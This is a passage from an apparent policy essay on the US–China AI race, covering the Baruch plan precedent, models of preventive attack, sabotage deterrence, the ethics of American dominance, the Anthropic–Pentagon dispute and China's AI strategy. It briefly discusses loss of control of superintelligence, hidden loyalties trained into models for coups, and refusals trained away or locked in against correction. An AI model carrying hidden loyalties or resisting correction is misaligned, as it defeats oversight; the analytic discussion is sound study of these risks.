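The closest precedent for such a bargain is the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, drafted a plan for international control. They thought inspectors could never keep up if each nation ran its own uranium mines and enrichment plants, so they proposed that an international authority own or manage all the dangerous activities and leave the harmless ones to national governments. Any country that ran its own enrichment plant would then be in open breach, whatever purpose it claimed. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would still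 have theirs, and a year or more of warning before it had a useful number of bombs.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that violators should face swift and certain punishment, which no member of the Security Council should be able to veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in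 the Security Council.

One cause of the failure was the order of concessions. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its programme while the United States still had its bombs. Even after dismantling them, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have lost its advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Baruch's additions made agreement harder. Most members of the United Nations sided with Washington at the time, so without a veto Stalin would have had to submit to a majority he expected to be hostile. Acheson thought the clause on punishment was almost certain to make the Russians refuse.

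The monopoly was also temporary, and Stalin knew it. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and spies inside the Manhattan Project had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. He lost nothing by letting the talks drag on, while an agreement would have stopped his programme before it produced a bomb. The Americans expected their monopoly to last longer than it did. Groves had guessed that the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years, and in the summer of 1949 the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

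The United States also did not have much of a threat to bargain with. It had about nine bombs in 1946 and was demobilising its army. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that it should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control, but Truman never did.

Historians still disagree about whether better terms would have worked. They probably wouldn't have, because Stalin wanted his own bomb and would hardly have let foreigners inspect his country. A future bargain over AI could go better if the rival also feared losing control of its own system, which Stalin had no reason to fear with a bomb. Waiting would then be dangerous for the rival too. But an American government that offered China a similar deal while holding a short lead would face the same problem of who gives something up first, and it could easily make the same mistake about how long the lead would last.

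### A pause for safety work

A leading state that feared its own technology could stop just short of superintelligence and use its lead to work on alignment. Its rivals might pause too, but they could also use the time to overtake it. The leader therefore has to know how far ahead it is, and the CIA's record suggests this is difficult. In September 1949 the agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets had already tested one that August.

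Even a perfectly timed pause protects people only from the leader's own AI. If the rival builds an unsafe system a year later, the leader has merely postponed the danger, so it would have to share its safety methods and hope the rival used them. Rendall and colleagues think this is realistic because no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. It may be harder to get the leader's own government to use its lead to make AI safe, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

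### Staying ahead while others catch up

The leader might do nothing dramatic and treat AI as a permanent competition. Mazarr, who works at RAND, suggests a similar strategy in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which he calls tentative. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so there will be no single moment when one country can impose its will. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while the United States watches China's progress closely, keeps investing so that it does not fall far behind, and hardens its infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller likewise put avoiding disaster and keeping options open ahead of winning.

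Rivals would respond by copying the leader and adopting AI faster. This can be stable as long as each side believes it could survive the other's next advance. Bauschard suggests judging whether a lead is dangerous by asking whether the advantage works reliably in the real world, whether the leader can deploy it at scale, and whether it will outlast the next model release. An advantage that failed these tests would give a rival little reason to panic.

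The weakness of this endgame is that both sides keep building more capable systems under competitive pressure. Mazarr expects a series of separate incidents caused by misuse or loss of control, and he thinks resilience can absorb them. The Hugging Face break-in is one such incident. Resilience might not absorb an incident involving a much more capable system. Mazarr also grants that his argument would change if one side saw a sudden threshold approaching.

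### The approach to victory

A rival that expects to lose permanently has the strongest reason to act before the leader finishes. RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses four variables, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

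A state gains by attacking the leader if s × r × L is greater than C. Here L is the harm the state would suffer if the leader used its new power against it, r is the probability that the leader would do so, s is the probability that an attack would prevent this, and C is the expected harm from attacking. Suppose that subjugation and nuclear war would each do the state 100 units of harm, that r is 50 per cent and s is 40 per cent, and that an attack has a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. The expected benefit is 20 and the expected harm is 10, so the state attacks. If the leader disperses and hardens its data centres until s is 15 per cent, the benefit falls to 7.5 and the state no longer gains by attacking. The leader could get a similar result by reassuring the other state. If r falls to 20 per cent while s stays at 40, the benefit is 8. The numbers are only illustrations, but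 by this reasoning an attack on a nuclear power can look rational to a government that is frightened enough of losing.

Burdette and Demelash found that the danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first. Clark points out that this creates a dilemma for people who want to warn governments about powerful AI, because officials who believe them may become more willing to attack.

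They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The rule above suggests why. A state that already has AGI may have better weapons, which raise its chance of success and lower its costs, and it no longer has to guess what AGI can do. If they are right, a monopoly maintained by policing other projects is the outcome most likely to lead to war, and the danger of an attack continues after one state has won the race to AGI.

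War is one of the three risks in the title of the paper by Rendall and colleagues, along with a rival overtaking the state that started the race and people losing control of the AI. They give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack to stop a rival. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over seemingly harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They also warn that states could miscalculate, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Both sides might expect to win a war, and one might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

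*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that American laboratories probably could not stop Chinese intelligence from following their progress, so Beijing would not be taken by surprise. But more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubts make an early attack less likely, but if Beijing changed its mind late, it would have little time to respond in any way other than attacking.

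In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening sabotage, from covert tampering with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues reply that the threat is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither could tell when its rival had come close enough to superintelligence to justify a war. Mazarr adds that the Cold War balance rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas this arrangement would keep both sides permanently ready to attack first. The reply is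 stronger against bombing than against covert sabotage, which does not need to reach every site. Sabotage usually delays a project rather than ending it, though, and the victim can retaliate in kind.

### What a lead of months allows

If the American lead is only several months, most of these endgames are out of reach. To disarm a nuclear rival, the leader would have to invent the means, build them and plan the attack before the rival had a similar system. To enforce a monopoly, it would have to stop the rival's programme just as quickly, before its own forces had benefited much from the new AI. Governments are also slow. In the crisis exercises run by Predd and colleagues, the more aggressive responses would have required officials to bypass usual procedures.

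Bargaining also takes longer than a few months. The United States and the Soviet Union needed two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, to agree on their first limits on missiles, and a rival that expected to catch up could keep talking until it did. A pause for safety work can fit within a short lead, since a three-month lead allows up to three months of testing. Staying ahead doesn't require converting the lead into anything else, but it leaves the rivalry unresolved.

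RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. Suppose AI made research ten times faster once a laboratory reached a certain level, and the rival reached that level three months after the leader. By then the leader would have made what was previously 30 months of progress. This could be decisive in cyberattack, but it would help much less with building drones or negotiating a treaty. The leader would also have to keep its model secret, because a theft in the third month would end the lead.

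## Whether American dominance would be benevolent, limited and justified

If the United States gained a decisive lead in AI, no other country could force it to use that lead well. Advocates of dominance usually expect it to behave decently, or at least much better than China would. Rivals have to decide whether they believe this before the lead exists, and a government that expects the worst has a reason to attack while it still can. The moral case for seeking dominance also depends heavily on how the winner would behave.

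### Why a winner might restrain itself

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry set out the best-known theory of self-restraint by a dominant power in *After Victory* (2001). A state that has just won a major war knows that its advantage will shrink. It can exploit that advantage while it lasts, or build an international order that will still suit it when it is weaker. Other states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, so it offers a bargain. It joins institutions that limit its freedom, and they accept its leadership instead of forming alliances against it. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this bargain more believable, because foreigners can watch their debates, lobby their officials and see how hard it is for a leader to reverse course alone.

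American policy after 1945 fits the theory well. The United States had the only atomic bombs and by far the largest economy, yet it paid to rebuild western Europe and joined NATO, which acts only when every member agrees. When France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told American troops to leave, the United States withdrew them, whereas the Soviet Union invaded Hungary when it tried to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956.

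American institutions can restrain a president too. Congress cut off money for the war in Indochina in 1973, courts can strike down presidential orders, and voters can replace the government. The Chinese Communist Party faces no competitive elections and no independent courts, so nobody outside the Party could easily stop a leader who abused a decisive lead. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) lists the actors he most fears could use AI to seize power. The Party comes first because China is strong in AI and has an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, ahead of AI companies such as his own.

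### Where the restraints are weakest

Ikenberry's bargain depends on a leader that expects to decline and needs other states' help. A government that believed its lead in AI would keep growing would have no future weakness to insure against. If it also had automated factories and weapons, it would need fewer foreign bases, workers and soldiers. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect restraint from a state with a decisive strategic advantage than from one whose lead everyone expects to end.

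Elections also protect voters better than they protect foreigners. Britain gave the vote to more of its own people during the nineteenth century while ruling India without Indians' consent. The United States helped overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953 and Guatemala's elected president in 1954. In 2003 it invaded Iraq without UN Security Council authorisation, and American voters re-elected the president the following year.

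Congress has lost some of its control over the use of force. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper about how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) point to air strikes that presidents ordered without prior approval from Congress, on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. Government lawyers argued that the Libyan operation did not count as "hostilities", which would have triggered a 60-day limit, and that the Syrian strikes did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Lawyers could make the same arguments about a short attack by software and drones.

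The alliances that Ikenberry described have weakened as well. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally, and a few months later he imposed tariffs on most of America's partners. Nine countries still joined the technology declaration of November 2026, so they evidently see some advantage in American leadership. But a country that joins because it has no better supplier of chips has little power to restrain the United States.

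AI could also let someone seize or keep power illegally without the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, which has been necessary until now. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament moved slowly, and within hours lawmakers voted to end it. The country's Constitutional Court later said the soldiers' half-hearted conduct had helped make the vote possible.

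"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three dangers that arise when a coup no longer needs the help of officials and soldiers. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later adopts. A handful of people could have sole access to the best systems for hacking, planning and designing weapons. The paper recommends that developers prohibit their models from helping with coups, that auditors search for hidden loyalties, and that several independent bodies share access to the most powerful systems.

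A race for supremacy works against the last recommendation, because secrecy and central control help to protect the lead. The scenarios require AI reliable enough to replace people in large numbers, and armies adopt new technology slowly. But a country could reach that point gradually, through a series of sensible purchases, without ever deciding to give up the protection that reluctant soldiers provide.

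### Amodei's limits and the Pentagon

Amodei wants to arm democracies with AI but limit what they do with it. He would have them use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He finds it harder to draw a line on fully autonomous weapons and AI-made strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves, and he urges great caution. His main fear about automated forces is that one person or a few people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, so he suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive.

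His company was already arguing with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, about two of these limits. Judge Rita Lin sets out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet be trusted to kill without supervision, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

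On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the department would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since one implied the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade all military contractors to do business with the company, including business unrelated to defence.

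Lin ruled against the government on most points on 27 August. She found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had acted from a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". Anthropic had no technical means of altering or switching off a model the department had already installed. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the official negotiating with Amodei had written to him that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

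A month later, on 25 September, a different court, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under a different statute by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the company had noble intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. The department may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though the ruling does not cover the rest of the government. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she did not think the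 statute covered a supplier that is open about the limits it enforces.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

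The government's supporters have a good argument about democracy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) says that those most accountable to the American people should define the terms of war, and that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep a private veto over lawful operations. Most people who believe in democracy would not want a company's chief executive to choose a country's military targets. But limiting the military to lawful operations protects citizens only as well as the law does. Amodei says the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI could now transcribe them all and work out who is disloyal. Congress has not yet decided whether to allow that.

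The dispute provides evidence about how well domestic limits work. It is not evidence that the department planned to spy on Americans, since an official can refuse to sign away an option he never means to use. A company refused, sued the president and won in one court. But that court's final ruling came six months after the orders, which would be a long time in a fast takeoff. The company's refusal also did little to limit the government. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The appeals court's April decision not to suspend the designation is also discouraging. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", and a government that expected a long contest for supremacy could often point to an emergency.

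### How a leader could make a believable promise

The United States could try to reassure its rivals by promising never to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest call such a threat "trampling", and they recommend considering the promise for America's own sake, because it might prevent a war. But a government about to gain overwhelming power has a strong incentive to make the promise whether or not it means to keep it.

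A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing extra to a restrained one, and that either would lose 30 in a preventive war. If breaking a public promise means losing 20 in reputation, the aggressive government will make the promise, wait until it has its advantage, then break it and end up 80 ahead. It will keep the promise only if it would lose at least 100 by breaking it. Spending money in advance to show good faith works even less well. A restrained government would spend at most 30 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would spend up to 130 because it would also gain dominance. The aggressive government can therefore match anything the restrained one would spend, so the rival cannot tell them apart by their spending.

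A state may become less restrained as it gains power. A penalty that looks huge today may look trivial once AI has made the state many times richer, and other countries will be less able to impose it. The government may also change, because new leaders take office and people may become more aggressive once they can get away with it. A Chinese official who fully trusted the current president would still have to worry about the next one.

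Patell and Guest think the problem is easier in practice, because rivals will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would get it. Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually. Reassurance then only has to convince them that an attack isn't worth the risk, and the promise only has to last until the balance of power changes.

Some of their measures need no new technology. The president could appoint people with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike. Congress would have to word that law carefully, because one earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-run first strike might do neither. Congress could also close the exceptions that let a president keep a covert operation from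 the full intelligence committees indefinitely, and bar the defence secretary from restricting details of secret AI weapons programmes to a few members.

The government could also have developers write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. In 2026 it did almost the opposite, insisting that suppliers remove restrictions. Under the appeals court's reasoning, a company that trained such restrictions into a model against the department's wishes could lose its defence work. The government could still require the restrictions itself, which would send rivals a stronger signal than a company's policy.

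The more powerful measures would need inventions or very unusual concessions:

- Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The stake would have to be large enough to outweigh the gains from dominance, and the United States would have to be unable to take the chips back by force first.
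- "Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. They would have to make up much of the American arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool them about whether an attack had happened. A weapon that merely switches itself off outside a permitted area would be easier to build, because it only has to know where it is.
- A country could also arrange for some of its own key systems to lock automatically if it launched a first strike. Rivals would then have an incentive to fake the evidence of one.

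Engineers cannot yet make an AI system follow its rules reliably, and anyone who holds a copy of a model can cheaply train away its refusals. Inspectors have no established way to confirm how a secret model will behave, or that a country has no hidden models. A model that refused to help conquer a country might still help build a successor that would agree, or design an ordinary weapon that could be used for the conquest. Developers could try to make every later generation of models inherit the refusal, but Patell and Guest warn that this might prevent people from correcting a misaligned system, and would let someone lock in bad principles as easily as good ones. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic measures today, and are not sure that it should.

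### The case for seeking supremacy

A government may defend its people and may prepare to do so before an attack. If China would use a decisive advantage to subjugate the United States, gaining that advantage first looks like self-defence. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state may strike first when it faces a serious and active threat, but not merely because a neighbour is growing more powerful. Building AI is not an act of war, so it needs less justification than a first strike. Even so, self-defence justifies only as much power as defence requires, which might be the ability to retaliate and to keep hospitals and power stations running under attack.

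If American dominance would be benevolent, the United States does little harm to others by seeking more power than it needs to defend itself, and an advocate can call the excess a safety margin. If it would not be benevolent, China has as strong a claim to defend itself by racing, so the self-defense argument justifies racing by both countries. China can make much the same claim even against a benevolent United States, provided it has good reason to be unsure of that benevolence.

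A more ambitious argument for American dominance is that the United States is a democracy. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. Established democracies have also seldom, if ever, gone to war with one another. If the first state to control advanced AI will influence institutions everywhere for a long time, it seems better for that state to be a democracy. Amodei goes further, raising the possibility that AI will make autocracy so oppressive that people can no longer accept it.

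This argument is convincing if the winner helps other countries to govern themselves and then gives up its special powers over them. But people value democracy partly because they think people should have some control over the power they live under, and foreigners would have no vote on American policy. The argument would fail altogether if the government used AI to escape its own courts and voters, because it would have destroyed what the race was supposed to protect. The pursuit of supremacy might have given it the means to do so.

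Many advocates prefer to defend American supremacy as the lesser evil, admitting that it would be unjust in some ways but arguing that the realistic alternative is worse. Suppose we score outcomes for the whole world, with 0 for an AI catastrophe, 20 for Chinese supremacy, 50 for a continuing balance of power, and 60 for American supremacy if it is benevolent or 30 if it is not. Racing has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and otherwise leads to American supremacy, so its expected score is 48 if that supremacy would be benevolent and 24 if it would not. Holding back leads to Chinese supremacy with probability r and to a balance of power otherwise, so its expected score is 50 − 30r.

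Racing is better if r is above about 7 per cent when the winner is benevolent, and above about 87 per cent when it is not. The scores are invented, but they show that an advocate who doubts American benevolence needs much stronger evidence that China would win than one who is confident of it. The calculation also favours racing by assuming that the United States would beat China if it tried.

### Objections on behalf of everyone else

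About 96 per cent of the world's people are not American, and they would share the danger if an American system escaped control. Most people would object if a neighbour stored explosives in his basement without asking, even if he planned to share the profits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. We accept other people's driving on these terms, because we can drive too and we all benefit from the roads.

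A benevolent winner could partly meet this standard by sharing medicines and wealth. But good intentions would not help if it lost control of its AI, and nobody would have asked a farmer in Kenya whether the possible cures were worth the danger. If the winner kept the benefits for itself, she would have faced the risk for nothing. The usual reply, that China would impose the same risk anyway, works only if an American programme adds no danger. It also doesn't excuse a government that refuses to discuss joint limits.

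Advocates of American dominance sometimes answer that a government's first duty is to its own citizens. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" (1988), treats such duties as a way of dividing up what we owe to everybody, much as a hospital assigns particular patients to each doctor. He argues that a government should look after its own people first because the world works better that way, but that this does not entitle it to harm other countries' citizens. People who think national loyalty matters for its own sake usually accept a similar limit. For example, a mother may pay for her own child's schooling, but she may not damage other children's schools to give him an advantage.

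Partiality would cause little trouble if the dominant country were benevolent, because it could favour its own citizens modestly and still leave everyone better off. Bostrom's common good principle would require more than that. Without that benevolence, the country would be using partiality to excuse taking from others. Partiality also cannot explain why the United States in particular should win, because Chinese officials owe their citizens the same loyalty.

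The strongest objection to American dominance, if we assume it would be benevolent, comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the US Republican Party). In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree because she depends on his staying kind. A country that kept its independence only because Washington chose to respect it would be in a similar position. Its government would probably make many decisions with American reactions in mind, even if nobody had threatened it.

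Defenders can reply that small countries already live like this beside large ones, and that most of them would prefer a kind master to a cruel one. Pettit's view allows for degrees of domination, so even by his standard a merciful hegemon is better than a brutal one. A leader would answer the objection if it could not interfere at will, because other states had votes it could not override or held chips it needed. A democracy that offered those guarantees early, while its rivals could still refuse its terms, would have a much better claim to lead than one that only promised to be good.

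## How China has responded to American strategies of dominance

Chinese leaders have had to plan for an American lead without knowing whether it will become decisive or how Washington would use it. Since 2022 they have mostly acted to make China harder to coerce, though in public they mostly talk about cooperation. Chinese scholars argue with American proposals far more freely than with their own government. Censors limit what scholars can publish and state newspapers choose which experts to quote, so published opinion is probably narrower than actual opinion.

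### What Beijing proposes

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The initiative calls for testing AI systems according to their risk, giving developing countries a larger voice and keeping AI under human control. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for sanctions and export controls, and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Chinese officials have combined calls for AI safety with these objections ever since.

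In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for global dominance in AI, the Chinese government released a 13-point action plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese plan covers data centres, electricity, open-source software, technical standards, risk testing and sharing information about threats. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

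Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. He called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi said it answered the call of the Global South, and he offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars.

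By late 2026 WAICO had a founding agreement, a headquarters city and a list of members. Its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but it has announced no inspections and no limits on what members may build, so it does not amount to mutual restraint. It looks more like a counterpart to the entente. WAICO offers developing countries help without asking them to change how they govern. The two blocs also compete for some of the same countries. Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO, and the American licensing rule of November 2026 for advanced chips in foreign data centres covers both.

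*China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) describes Beijing's aim as an equal role when governments set AI standards. That would explain why Chinese officials prefer the United Nations, where most members are developing countries, to a group that American companies or allies design and later invite China to join.

In his July speech Xi again said that AI must stay under human control, in line with his November 2024 agreement with President Biden that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), he also objected in the speech to stretching the idea of national security and to putting one country's security above that of others. But his commitment to human control is vague. In autumn 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for AI to stay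 under human control, possibly with a global oversight body. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that neither China nor the United States signed.

Chinese officials also use the word "controllable" (可控) in more than one sense. When they say that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable", they can mean that people should keep control of it. In another stock phrase, 自主可控, or "independent and controllable", the word describes technology whose supply foreigners cannot cut off.

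### Chips and adoption

China wanted its own chip industry long before the American export controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its 2015 industrial strategy, Made in China 2025. Until the controls began in October 2022, Chinese AI companies could buy better chips from Nvidia and had little reason to buy domestic ones. The controls led them to buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

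In July 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a deliberately weakened chip that it had blocked in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the idea was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Within weeks Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia said in its annual report, cited by InfoCom, that by the end of its 2026 financial year it could effectively no longer compete for China's data-centre business, and that its exclusion had helped rivals build larger communities of customers and developers.

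Refusing the chips deprived Chinese laboratories of compute that they needed and could have bought legally. The refusal makes sense if Beijing thinks depending on American chips is the greater danger, since Washington could block the H20 again at any time. Beijing has responded by relying more on Chinese suppliers, both when Washington withheld chips and when it allowed their sale.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips partly by linking many of them into one machine. At the July 2026 conference it showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which it says is suitable for training large models. Such machines need more chips and electricity to do the same work, so China gains independence but pays more for its computing.

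Beijing also competes on adoption, where a shortage of the best chips matters less. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through research, industry, consumer products, public services and government. One target is more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, restated the policy in a September 2026 essay, translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026). Chen wants China to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on itself and emphasise applications, with security as the baseline. He also calls AI a new arena for rivalry among the major powers. His government therefore treats AI partly as a general-purpose technology, as in the comparison with electricity, but still considers the contest important.

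### Giving models away

Many leading Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. This suits a country short of chips because users supply their own hardware. It also lets Chinese companies undercut American rivals that charge for access. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan analysis which found that two Chinese models released over the summer performed nearly as well as the best American models, while being free to download and much cheaper to run.

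Chinese open models have spread widely. The hosts of the advisory firm Trivium China's podcast report that roughly 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, which are adapted from existing models, start from a Chinese one. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, claims more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, according to Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*. The share of derivative models is better evidence of influence, because software can download the same model many times without anyone using it much.

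Officials have turned Chinese companies' practice of releasing open models into foreign policy. Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies in September, and China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) presents open models as a way to prevent large technology companies from having exclusive control of AI. Poorer countries that build their services on Chinese models also have a reason to oppose American attempts to shut China out.

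Open release makes restraint harder, however, because a company cannot recall a model once people have copied it. If the model turned out to be dangerous, neither Beijing nor a treaty inspector could do much about the copies. Schaefer thinks a major security incident is the one thing that might change Beijing's mind about open weights. Based on its handling of COVID-19, she expects that Beijing would then cut off other countries' access to Chinese models and not share what had happened, just when those countries most needed to know.

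### Rare earths as leverage

In an April 2020 speech, more than two years before the main American chip controls, Xi said China should make international supply chains more dependent on it to gain a powerful ability to retaliate and deter (反制和威慑能力) if foreigners cut off its supplies. China has such a position in rare earths. It mines most of the world's supply and refines an even larger share.

China first used this leverage on a large scale against President Trump's tariffs. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some carmakers had to halt production within weeks. Under a deal that summer, China approved more licences and the United States lifted its recent restrictions on chip-design software.

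The second confrontation concerned chips more directly. On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later Beijing announced rules that would have required licences even for foreign-made products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. At the end of October Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Mint reports that the two governments later agreed to extend the wider trade truce, due to expire on 10 November 2026, by two months.

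China's rare-earth controls helped it stop one American measure and soften another, but they did not end the ban on the best chips and chipmaking machines. They also give other countries a reason to open their own mines and refineries. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer. The controls may therefore work like America's chip controls, which hurt China at first and then pushed it to find other suppliers.

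### The reaction to the pacing proposal

Amodei published his pacing essay on 12 September 2026, and Chinese state media attacked it the next day. Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* describes his plan as choking off China first and negotiating a slowdown afterwards. But the commentary accepts that runaway AI is among the "global challenges faced by all of humanity", and argues that excluding China would make loss of control more likely.

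The Chinese version, Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), begins by saying that the proposal seems to advocate 反内卷 (opposing self-defeating competition) in the AI industry. Beijing uses the same term for its campaign against price wars among makers of electric cars and solar panels, so the idea of competing less would have been familiar and respectable to Chinese readers. The article objects to the restrictions on China that came with the proposal.

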